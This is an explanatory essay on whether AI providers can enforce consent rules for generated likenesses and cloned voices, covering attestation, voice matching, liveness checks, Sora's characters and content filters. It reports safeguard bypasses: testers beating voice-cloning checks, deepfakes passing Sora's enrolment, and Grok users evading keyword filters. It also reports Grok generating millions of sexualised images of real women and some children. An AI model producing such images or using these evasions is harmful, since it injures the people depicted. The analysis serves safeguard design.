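# Can AI Providers Enforce Use Conditions Such as Consent When Content Is Generated?

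## What does a consent rule ask of a provider, and what can the provider see?

An AI provider's acceptable-use policy sets out what customers may do with its system. Many of the rules are flat bans. Others are use conditions, which permit a use only if some fact holds, for example that the person whose face appears in a generated video has agreed to it. To apply a condition before any harm occurs, the provider has to act at the point of generation, between the user's request and the delivery of the output, when it can still refuse. Whether it can apply the condition then depends on what it can find out in that time.

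A provider can receive the same photograph and prompt whether or not the depicted person, the one whose likeness the output will reproduce, has consented. For example, a man might sign in to a video generator, upload a photograph of an adult woman at a dinner table, and type "make her turn to the camera and sing happy birthday." The request meets a consent condition if she is his sister and said yes on the phone, but not if she is a colleague who has never heard of the plan.

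Some products have accepted such requests. Sora, OpenAI's video app, let users animate photos of family and friends until it closed on 26 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload a picture of a person "after attesting that they have consent". Gemini, Google's assistant, accepts up to five images for a video, and Google instructs users in *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* to upload only photos they have the right to use.

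### From upload to output

The provider already knows a fair amount about the man when he presses the button. Under the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also logs his IP address, his device and the general area he connects from. If he has linked his address book, OpenAI has that too, and an entry for the woman would show that he has her phone number.

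The provider also receives her picture in the upload and a description of what he wants her to do in the prompt. Once the model has run, the provider has the finished video before he does. On Sora, OpenAI checked the prompt and then the output, including multiple frames and a transcript of the audio, for content such as sexual material.

The provider can't learn who she is from any of this. Software can compare a face with those of well-known people, and OpenAI took measures to block public figures on Sora unless they had opted in. But such checks don't cover most people, and abusers increasingly target people who aren't famous. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the message board 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets of AI "nudification", compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. To recognise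 everyone, a provider would need a database of everyone's faces, and OpenAI forbids its own customers to build that sort of database without the consent of the people in it.

The provider cannot be certain that the person in an uploaded image exists. *LPM 1.0* (2026), which describes a video model that animates a character from a reference picture, uses only synthetic faces in its demonstrations to avoid reproducing anyone's likeness without consent. A user could also upload a synthetic face. Mai and colleagues treat detecting a real, identifiable person in an image as an open technical problem, partly because no guidance specifies how close a likeness has to be. In one study they discuss, researchers used a similarity threshold to match synthetic faces to real people in the training data, and human reviewers then disagreed about whether some of the matched faces looked alike.

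If she agreed, she did so on the phone, and no part of that agreement passed through the provider's servers. A provider that decides on the request alone must treat the sister and the colleague alike. It either allows both videos, which is a false acceptance for the colleague, or blocks both, which is a false rejection for the sister. A better classifier would not help, because the two inputs are identical. Context can help, since an account that has uploaded photos of forty different women this week probably doesn't have their consent, but a single request from an ordinary account provides almost no evidence either way.

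### The people in the transaction, and the one outside it

Sora and Gemini users deal directly with the provider, but often there is a business in between. A greeting-card app, for example, might forward the photo and the prompt to a model through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. The provider then has an account for the app, not for the user. OpenAI's privacy policy does not apply to content it processes for API customers. Separate agreements cover that content, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lets the company use it to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, so OpenAI can still examine the photo. If anyone has the man's name and date of birth, it is the app.

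Providers respond by passing the duty to customers and end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that their end users follow its documentation, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the end users of any product built on its models. *LPM 1.0* recommends that systems built on its model require "verified authorization" before animating a specific person, but leaves others to work out what that would be. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, does not see the request at all.

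The woman in the video is not part of this chain, however long it grows. She has accepted no terms, may have no account, and learns of the video when somebody shows it to her. Sora's "characters" feature addressed this by making the depicted person a user. That person captured their own likeness, chose who could use it, could withdraw that access, and could see every video made with it, including drafts. The feature worked only for people who had signed up. For everyone else, the photo upload relied on the user's word that the person had consented.

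### What the clauses require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, bar the use of someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The company's service terms, updated a week earlier, are broader and forbid customers to use its image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights". A crude cartoon of the woman singing would probably comply with the usage policies, because nobody would take it for a recording, but the service terms would still require her express consent if it reproduces her likeness.

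Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) lists "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent" as an example of violating others' rights. The clause requires consent only where the law does, so anyone applying it must decide which country's law governs a birthday video before asking what the woman agreed to. None of these clauses defines consent or tells the user to keep proof of it.

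Some rules apply regardless of consent. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, that forbids users from altering a real person's image to show them in a sexual context, even if that person agreed. An early policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), went further and for a time banned users from uploading any realistic face, including their own or that of someone who had agreed.

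### What would make her consent valid

The AI companies' clauses don't specify what counts as consent, so it helps to use a standard that does. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the modern idea of consent to medical ethics, where consent has to be informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets the person withdraw it at any time.

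For her consent to be informed, the woman needs certain facts before she says yes. The EDPB (2026), the EU's board of data-protection regulators, lists the identity of the organisation responsible for the data, the purpose, the type of data and the right to withdraw. "Can I make a silly video of you?" probably falls short of that, though many honest brothers would ask nothing more. Only the two of them know what he told her.

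Whether she agreed voluntarily depends on the relationship between them. Under a GDPR recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw "without detriment". If the man is her manager, she may not be able to refuse freely, but a recording of her saying yes would look the same as a recording of a willing sister. A provider can therefore still be unsure whether consent was voluntary, even when it has evidence from the depicted person herself.

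To check whether consent is specific enough, the provider must compare what the man wants to make with what the woman allowed. The prompt shows what he wants to make, but the provider has no record of what she allowed. Consent to a birthday song does not cover an advertisement, and Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can foresee all that a generator might do with a likeness. The provider also cannot infer consent from the fact that she never objected, because the EDPB says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes are not consent.

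Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, and processing must stop once it is withdrawn. Someone who consents on Monday may withdraw by Friday, so even a perfect record of Monday's agreement would not show whether a request made that weekend has consent. The woman and the provider have no way to contact each other. Once the man has downloaded the file, the provider cannot stop him from using it.

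### The user's word, evidence, and someone else's word

A provider can handle a consent requirement in several ways, which the policies' wording blurs. Sora's users "attested" that they had consent. This was self-attestation, meaning the user states that a condition is met and nobody checks. Self-attestation may make an honest user stop and think, and it puts a dishonest user's false statement on record, which makes it simpler to close the account later. But it is a weak filter, because a user without consent can tick the same box as a user who has it.

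Verification means checking the condition against evidence other than the user's word. Microsoft, for example, provides a consent statement for synthetic copies of a voice. The speaker gives her own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings. This evidence comes from the person being copied, whereas the birthday request included no evidence from the person depicted. OpenAI needs no consent recording for a voice that a customer designs from a text description.

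An attestation, unlike a self-attestation, is a statement that something is true from a party the checker has reason to trust, in a form the checker can test. Most people have no agency that could issue one, but if the woman were an actor, hers might issue a digitally signed statement that she permits birthday greetings until the end of the year. The provider would then have to check the signature and decide whether to trust the agency, but would not need to hear from her.

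A provider can enforce a consent rule before or after it delivers a video. Before delivery, it can refuse the request after reading it or withhold the finished video after inspecting it. Only enforcement at this stage keeps the user from getting the video, but it requires the provider to know whether the person shown consented when it is least likely to have that information.

After content is generated, the provider looks for violations and penalises the account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including the use of someone's image without their consent. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, may impose restrictions for repeated ones, and allows appeals. By this stage, the provider may also have a complaint from the person depicted, which is good evidence that she did not agree. But she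 can complain only if she finds out, and for intimate images her complaint comes too late to prevent the harm, as Mai and colleagues regard generating a new image as itself a further victimisation.

Contracts and laws impose consequences outside the tool itself. The early DALL·E terms required users to indemnify OpenAI, meaning they had to cover its losses from their use of the tool. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the image is synthetic. These sanctions may deter the man, but they give the provider no new information about his request.

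### Sorting conditions by their proof

Consent is one of many use conditions, and some of the others are easier to check. The difficulty depends on where the proof would have to come from.

| The condition concerns | Example | What would prove it | Who has the proof at the point of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content | On Sora, stricter limits if a photo showed a child or young-looking person | The prompt, the upload or the output | The provider |
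| The user | At Anthropic, adjusted safeguards for security researchers who qualify for a verification programme | Records or documents about the user | The user |
| A third person | Consent of the depicted person; at Anthropic, a system owner's permission to probe the system for weaknesses | Word from that person, in a form the provider can test | Someone who is absent |
| Future use | At OpenAI, non-commercial use only for ChatGPT's spoken output; at Anthropic, review by a qualified person before medical advice reaches a patient | What the user later does | Nobody |

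A check can be wrong even when the provider has all the evidence. For example, a provider with the whole photograph may still misjudge whether the woman in it is seventeen or twenty. But the provider can measure such errors, and they become less common as the software improves. A provider has less direct access to facts about the user, but because the user wants the service, the provider can withhold it until the user supplies a document. Age is the fact about users that governments have most often required websites to check.

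To confirm a third person's consent, the provider depends on someone who is not present and may gain nothing by answering. A condition on future use is even harder to verify because the use has not happened when the content is generated, so the provider can collect at most a promise about what the user intends to do.

Many clauses combine several of these. An output breaks OpenAI's likeness rule, for example, only if it reproduces a real person's likeness, that person has not consented, and the result could pass as authentic. The provider can therefore approve an output if any one of these parts is false, and it can often settle the first or the last by looking at the output. A dragon singing happy birthday raises no question of consent, and a crude cartoon of the sister hardly raises one under this clause. The question remains for realistic video of someone who appears to be a real person,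 which is what the man asked for. Whether such a video could pass as authentic also depends on context, because a clip that fools nobody at the party may fool a stranger who receives it without the caption.

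## How do providers check consent today, and do the checks hold?

Some providers ask the user whether the depicted person agreed, and others ask the depicted person. Voice-cloning companies have gone furthest towards asking the person, because a recording of someone agreeing aloud contains both their answer and a sample of their voice, whereas a photograph doesn't show whether they agreed. Software can compare the voice sample with the audio the user wants to clone. Suppose the man with the birthday video also wants the woman in it to speak in her real voice, and has a minute of her voice messages on his phone. His next step depends on which service he picks.

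### The ticked box

At ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, a user can make an "instant" clone in a few minutes. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* lists the steps as uploading or recording the audio, naming the clone, confirming the right and the consent to make it, and saving. Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, an article on the company's site, lists only "consent confirmation" as the verification for instant clones, but ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes a voice check for both instant and professional clones. ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company's summary of its safeguards, mentions "technological verification" only for the slower professional tool, so users making instant clones probably only have to give this confirmation. Gemini and Sora have similarly relied on the user's word for photographs.

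In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*, testers could "easily create" a clone from publicly available audio with those four, which had no technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker had agreed.

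NBC Miami reported that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked the testers to tick a box. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but the testers easily got past that too, which is why some headlines counted five failures instead of four. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. This was the only safeguard NBC rated as even "somewhat effective", because faking the recording would require a voice clone from another service.

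The study was small, with six products and one team of testers, but its size hardly matters for judging a tick box. Anyone who ticks the box gets through, so there is no error rate to estimate.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, argues that Speechify's consent declaration is both ineffective and deceptive. The students found that a user of Speechify Studio, the company's tool for creators and businesses, could sign the declaration with any name, and with a different name for each voice. They argue that it deceives because a reasonable customer who sees a consent step will assume that the company blocks cloning without consent. This is an advocate's document and no court has ruled on it, but the students did test the product, and they cloned both a private person and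 Joe Biden.

One argument for the consent checkbox is that it deters misuse by adding friction. ElevenLabs says it aims to "maximize friction for bad actors" while keeping the service smooth for everyone else, though nobody seems to have measured how many people the checkbox stops. Also, a user who has declared that he had a colleague's consent can't later claim he didn't know he needed it. The company can ban him for the false declaration alone, without arguing that the clone did any harm. ElevenLabs says that it bans persistent or serious violators, refers crimes to law enforcement, and can trace any audio to the user who generated it.

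All of this except the friction depends on the account being traceable to a real person. Speechify asked only for an email address at sign-up, according to the Consumer Federation of America, so a banned user could return within minutes using a new address. At the time of the Consumer Reports test, ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the other four charged nothing. Even a $1 card payment links a false declaration to someone. People who use a cloning service through an app built on it are harder to identify. Speechify now lets these apps attach an end-user identifier to each request, so it can block one abuser without cutting off the whole app.

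The critics are right that a consent checkbox prevents very little, much like the self-declared ages that websites used to accept. But it still has some value, which depends mainly on how well the provider can find users who tick it falsely and keep them out. Providers can also easily address the charge of deception by presenting the box as the user's promise rather than as a check. Another feature of Speechify Studio is harder to excuse. It told users to read a script aloud but, in the students' tests, accepted audio that didn't match the script at all.

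### From a promise to a spoken statement

Of the four companies that had only a consent checkbox in March 2025, PlayHT has since closed. Biometric Update reported that Meta bought its parent company, and The AI Map's *Play.ht Shut Down* (2026) quotes the closure notice. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) analyses a court case between Lovo and two voice actors over clones of their voices. ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, but still appears to rely on the user's word for instant clones of anyone else's voice.

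Speechify has changed its consent check the most, at least for developers who use its API. They used to send the speaker's full name and email address as proof of consent, and nobody checked either. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the replacement, in which the developer's app requests a phrase from Speechify, the speaker reads it aloud, and the app sends in the recording along with the sample for cloning. Speechify switched off the old method on 23 September 2026, six weeks after announcing the change. It normally gives developers twelve months, and explained the shorter notice by calling unchecked cloning "a safety liability".

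At first, Speechify's new check compared the words with the phrase but not the voice with the sample, so the man could have read the phrase himself and cloned his colleague's voice. Speechify announced a fix in its API changelog in August. A recording now fails if the voice differs from the one in the sample, and "permission relayed by somebody else" no longer counts.

Voices that customers cloned under the old rule still work, including any they cloned without consent. The new rule applies only to the API, which Speechify's *Voice Cloning* documentation separates from the company's consumer app. The students complained about Studio in July, before the API changed, and the new rule doesn't fix the problems they found there.

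Other companies also ask for a spoken statement. Runway's *Voice verification* says that users of its video tools must read a brief script before they can train a custom voice for speech or lip-syncing. OpenAI prescribes one sentence in each of 16 languages and fails any recording that departs from it. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documentation gives the same English sentence apart from the company's name, and customers cannot substitute their own wording.

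What the speaker learns before she agrees depends on the wording of the consent statement. In OpenAI's statement, she declares that she owns the voice and lets OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The statement doesn't mention the app that asked for the recording, such as a greeting-card app. Microsoft's statement is better in this respect because the speaker names the company that will use her recordings. Neither statement specifies what the copy will be made to say, so if a woman reads one for a birthday song, her recorded consent also covers an advertisement.

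### How a voice match works

A consent statement is much stronger when the provider also checks who spoke it. The speaker first says a sentence, which can be fixed, as at OpenAI and Google, or new each time. In *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a demonstration by the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, a language model writes a new sentence for each speaker. This sentence states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model, and a second sentence about the weather or the coffee adds a wider range of sounds.

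The woman reads the sentence aloud. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and the provider compares the transcript with the sentence. If she misreads a word, Speechify shows an error and lets her try again. This step checks only the words, so anyone who read them correctly would pass.

Next, a speaker model converts the consent recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the model on many speakers so that recordings of the same person produce similar vectors, whatever the person says, and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. The provider also runs the model on the sample to be cloned, in this case the minute of voice messages, so that it can compare the two vectors.

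Software often compares the vectors by cosine similarity. It multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Real vectors may have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Say the voice messages give (0.6, 0.8) and the woman's reading gives (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If the man reads the sentence and his voice gives (1, 0), its similarity to the voice messages is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.75, the provider accepts her reading and refuses his.

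This check lets the provider distinguish two requests that would otherwise look the same, because the sister can read the sentence and the colleague, who has never heard of the plan, won't. The provider doesn't need a database of everyone's voices, because it compares two recordings with each other without identifying the speaker. The check does make the process less convenient for honest users. Speechify's phrase expires soon after it is issued, so the sister has to be available when her brother is making the video.

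Hugging Face's demonstration uses the consent recording itself as the voice sample, which is possible because some systems can now clone a voice from a single sentence. The person who gives consent is then automatically the person whose voice the system copies, so no comparison is needed. A company that wants half an hour of audio for a better clone can't do this and has to check that the longer recording matches the consent recording.

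xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement describes a two-stage check of this kind. The user reads a passphrase, the software matches the words in real time, and a speaker model then compares the passphrase with the full recording. (The company's console now carries the SpaceXSI name.) The passphrase in xAI's illustration is "My voice is my key". A woman whose brother asked her to read that into his phone would have no idea that he meant to copy her voice. It may show that she was present, but as evidence of consent it is much weaker than a sentence that mentions cloning.

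xAI also claims more than its other pages bear out. According to the announcement, nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording, or clone anyone else's voice. xAI's *Clone your voice*, the product page, invites users to upload a short recording, although it adds that the recording must match the passphrase. In the developer documentation, xAI's *Custom Voices*, customers with an Enterprise contract create voices by sending an audio file, and the file is the only thing they have to send. The documentation describes no passphrase for them. Perhaps xAI vets these customers in some other way, as OpenAI does when it limits cloning from recordings to eligible organisations that apply through its sales team. But then the protection comes from knowing the customer, and "you can't clone someone else's voice" is too strong.

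### Is anyone there?

A speaker model tests whether two recordings sound like the same person, and voice cloning is designed to produce recordings that do. A synthetic recording of the consent sentence in that person's voice may therefore score as well as a real one. NBC noted this weakness in Descript's safeguard, and Hugging Face concedes that its own demonstration is "not foolproof" because another speech generator could produce the matching phrase.

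Providers therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the microphone or camera. To control how the recording is made, Hugging Face recommends taking audio straight from a microphone and refusing uploaded files. Providers can also ask for a new sentence, which nobody can have recorded earlier, and make it expire quickly to leave less time for fabricating a recording. Speechify's phrases work once, for one customer account, and only for a short time. A fixed sentence lacks this protection because its words don't show when they were spoken. Some systems also analyse the signal for traces of a loudspeaker or a speech generator. The equivalent check for a face has the person move or speak on cue while software looks for signs of a screen, a mask or a generated image.

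None of these checks proves consent. ElevenLabs says its own voice check shows "only that the requester was present and actively participating", not that the recording belongs to that person. An employee who read the sentence with a manager standing next to them would also pass.

Liveness checks exclude some honest people. Voice-cloning companies point out that their products help people who have lost the ability to speak, and xAI lists such people among the intended users in the same announcement that rules out existing recordings. But someone who has already lost her voice has only existing recordings and can't read a passphrase aloud, so no adjustment to the software will let her pass. A provider that wants to serve her needs another route, such as having a person review her documents, and must protect that route from abuse too.

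### Setting the threshold

Two recordings of the same person never give the same vector. A cold, a poor microphone or background noise lowers the score and can cause the check to reject the genuine speaker. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises users to match the speaking style and sound of the uploaded audio. Those who fail every attempt must wait 24 hours or ask support to clear their record. The provider can reduce false rejections by lowering the threshold, but this also lets in more impostors, because some score nearly as high as a genuine speaker with a cold. Raising the threshold keeps more impostors out but rejects more genuine speakers.

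Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people enrol a voice and 1,000 of them are impostors. The check wrongly accepts 2% of impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users. It admits 20 impostors, whereas a tick box would have admitted all 1,000. It also refuses 2,970 of the 99,000 genuine users, who make up about three quarters of the 3,950 people refused. Most of the complaints that reach the provider's support staff will therefore be legitimate, which creates steady pressure to loosen the check.

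Now suppose the impostors switch to synthetic speech and the false acceptance rate rises to 50%. The check then admits 500 of them, while still refusing genuine users 2,970 times. The provider could respond with a stricter threshold or a liveness check. The last two rows of the table assume that a stricter threshold brings the error rates to 30% and 10%, and that a liveness check stops four in five of the synthetic voices that pass the match but also turns away 2% of genuine users.

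| Check | False acceptance | False rejection | Impostors admitted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked box, if every impostor ticks it | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Voice match, no synthetic speech | 2% | 3% | 20 | 2,970 |
| Voice match against synthetic speech | 50% | 3% | 500 | 2,970 |
| Stricter threshold against synthetic speech | 30% | 10% | 300 | 9,900 |
| Original threshold plus liveness check | 10% | 4.9% | 100 | about 4,890 |

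With these numbers, adding a liveness check works better than raising the match threshold, and the reason applies more generally. Good synthetic speech scores about as high as genuine speech, so a threshold that excludes it also excludes many genuine users. A liveness check tests for something other than resemblance. However, it adds its own errors to those of the match, because a genuine user must now pass both tests.

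Allowing retries changes the error rates again. If attempts were independent, an impostor with a 2% chance on each of three attempts would get in 5.9% of the time, so 59 impostors in 1,000 would succeed instead of 20. Hardly any genuine users would fail all three times. In practice the attempts aren't independent. A genuine user with a bad microphone still has it on her third try, and an impostor whose synthetic voice scored well once will probably score well again.

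It is hard to tell how realistic the 50% is, because xAI's announcement, Speechify's migration guide and OpenAI's documentation for custom voices don't give error rates for their checks. Outside tests of these products report whether the testers got past the check, not how often it fails. Consumer Reports found that Resemble AI's live recording was easy to get past, but that finding isn't a rate that can go in the table. A useful evaluation would run the same check on many genuine speakers and many synthetic ones, then publish how often it rejects the genuine speakers and how often it accepts the synthetic ones. Both rates are needed because a provider can make either one look good alone by moving the threshold.

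### Sora and the invited likeness

A voice match happens once, when the user creates the clone. After that, anyone with access to the clone can have it say new things, and the speaker may never hear them. OpenAI built Sora's likeness feature, first called "cameos" and later "characters", to keep the depicted person involved. She invited others to use her likeness, so the permission came from her own account. This was the strongest of the checks that these companies have used.

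OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, promising that "you are in control of your likeness end-to-end". Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reported for TIME that it passed a million downloads in under five days, even though users needed an invitation. To enrol, a user let the app scan her face for the data it needed to generate videos of her. She also went through a liveness check, which was meant to confirm that the face was hers to share.

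After enrolling, she could withdraw access and, according to OpenAI, delete or report any video made with her likeness, even another user's draft. She could also set stricter limits, for instance against major changes to her appearance or embarrassing situations. For the birthday video, the sister would have enrolled once and given her brother access, and she would have seen his draft before the party.

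Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, got past the enrolment check within 24 hours for every person it tried to impersonate. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI said that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system of CEOs and entertainers" and that it was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse.

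Reality Defender sells protection against deepfakes and OpenAI was defending a new product, so both had reasons to describe the effort as they did. They agree that the check failed but disagree about how much skill it took to beat it. The difference matters to the woman at the dinner table, because if an impersonation takes specialists, impostors will mostly target famous people, but if a teenager can manage it, anyone with a few videos online is exposed. The test also doesn't give an error rate, because the TIME article doesn't say how many people the company tried to impersonate. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

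A failure at enrolment also does more damage in a system like Sora's than at a service with a tick box, because whoever enrols gets the controls. If an impostor enrols as the colleague, he decides who may use her face, and the drafts appear in his account. She can't withdraw permission because the account isn't hers, and anyone who checks will find what looks like a consenting user.

The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in, yet his voice and likeness appeared in Sora videos soon after the launch. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. Apparently nobody had to fool the liveness check, because the model could produce Cranston without an enrolled character. An enrolment check covers only videos made from enrolled characters, so every other way of generating a person's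 likeness needs its own filter.

After Cranston complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI strengthened its guardrails on voice and likeness, promised to handle complaints quickly, and signed a joint statement with him, the union, two large talent agencies and the agents' association. This remedy worked for a famous man with a union's support, but it would be harder to arrange for the colleague, whom a filter for well-known faces doesn't cover.

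Even when the right person enrols and agrees, the consent can cover too much. The reporter Katie Notopoulos chose the setting that let anyone make videos with her likeness. She then found that a stranger had made one showing her pregnant, and that his whole profile consisted of videos of women with big, pregnant bellies, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted her account on his blog, called the problem intractable because he could hardly imagine a classifier that would catch so many fetishes.

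An identity check would not have helped Notopoulos, because she was who she said she was and had opened her likeness to everyone. She had not agreed to the stranger's purpose, but a video of a pregnant woman looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the rest of the profile. She had access to the videos made with her likeness, so she found this one herself and could have it removed, but only after the stranger had made it. Limiting her likeness to people she knew well would have protected her better, because she could have guessed what they would do with it.

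In March 2026 OpenAI let users animate photographs of people who had not enrolled, so Sora returned to the weakest kind of check for those people. To compensate, OpenAI restricted these videos with guardrails that it described as stricter than those for characters. Unlike someone who has enrolled, a person in an uploaded photo can't watch what others make of her and object, so the provider has more reason to limit what the video may show.

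There was little time to see whether the arrangement worked. OpenAI described it in a safety page dated 23 March. The next day, the company announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app", as Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported. The characters feature closed with the app on 26 April.

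## Can a provider refuse the request instead of asking about consent?

When Sora began to accept photographs of people who had not enrolled, OpenAI could not check their consent, so it restricted what the videos could show. A provider can go further and ban a whole class of output regardless of consent, such as sexual images of real people, so that it has to judge only the content.

Suppose the man with the dinner photograph asks the generator to undress the woman instead of making her sing. To enforce a consent rule, the provider would need to know whether she is his wife, who said yes, or a colleague he never asked. A provider that bans such requests doesn't need to know, because it refuses both. It accepts wrongly refusing the couple in order to protect the colleague.

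The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation into the Grok chatbot under Canada's privacy law, reaches much the same conclusion. The companies behind Grok had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, and argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The commissioner answered that the companies had built and hosted the tool, and that where consent "is not, and likely cannot, be verified", they should have had safeguards that kept Grok from generating sexualised deepfakes.

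### The layers of a content filter

To ban a type of content, a provider needs software that recognises it, and providers usually combine several filters. A prompt classifier checks the request before the generator runs. Developers train it on acceptable and unacceptable requests so that it can score new ones, and the provider refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Cruder versions look for particular words. xAI, Grok's developer, told the commissioner that its filters included classifiers that check for key words such as "child". Users can often describe the same picture in other words, and according to xAI and X, some Grok users did this in December 2025 with innocuous-looking terms.

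If the request includes a photograph, the provider can also check it for a face. Detecting a face is much easier than identifying the person, and a ban on sexual images of real people doesn't require identification. The face could be synthetic, which is hard to rule out, but the provider can treat every photographic face as real. The only requests this would wrongly block are those for sexual images of people who don't exist.

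Some providers also compare the face with those of well-known people, but this doesn't protect the growing share of targets who aren't famous. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of "nudification" requests on 4chan, earlier research overlooked this shift because private targets are scattered, their images circulate less widely and they get less public attention.

The language model can also refuse. In a chatbot, it typically reads the conversation before calling the image generator, and developers train it to decline certain requests. It can use context that a keyword filter would miss, such as what the user has said about the person in the photograph. But training only makes a refusal likely, so a request that is refused once may succeed on the next attempt.

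Last, an output classifier checks the finished image before the user receives it. It checks only the image, so the wording of the request no longer matters. The provider has already paid to generate the image by then, and a video requires checking many frames. Providers also use hash lists, which contain digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. These catch copies of listed images but not newly generated ones.

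Two filters that check different things catch more together than either does alone. If a prompt classifier stops 90% of prohibited requests and an output classifier stops 80% of the rest, together they stop 98%, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. They also block more permitted requests by mistake. If each wrongly stops 1% of these, together they stop almost 2%.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

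Grok, xAI's chatbot, had filters of this kind, and they failed on a very large scale. xAI offers Grok through an app, a website and the social network X, where a Grok account also answers users in public. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to X that let users edit images posted there, including other people's. Users began asking for images of real women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and the Grok account posted the results. Demand surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

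In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

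The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children as well. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, looked at the last week of December and, according to Computer Weekly, found that 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women.

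The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The sample doesn't support that claim, because the true number could be lower and the Center's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear.

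None of these counts measured consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs, or determined whether anyone had agreed. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. But a content filter can work without information about consent. Three journalists used two models to sort half a million images after Grok had posted them, so xAI could presumably have sorted them beforehand, although it would have had to sort every image within seconds.

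On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. But a provider learns nothing about the person in a photograph from a user's payment. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also stopped users from generating such images in places where the law forbids it.

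This was a ban on content, and it partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website still let users generate sexual content in private. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended the public account's safeguards to the app and the website on 14 January. Both statements can be true if the safeguards were in place but didn't work very well.

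### The Reuters test

Reuters tested Grok as the restrictions came in and published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that nine reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and made up stories about the subjects, for instance that the picture showed a colleague who had not consented.

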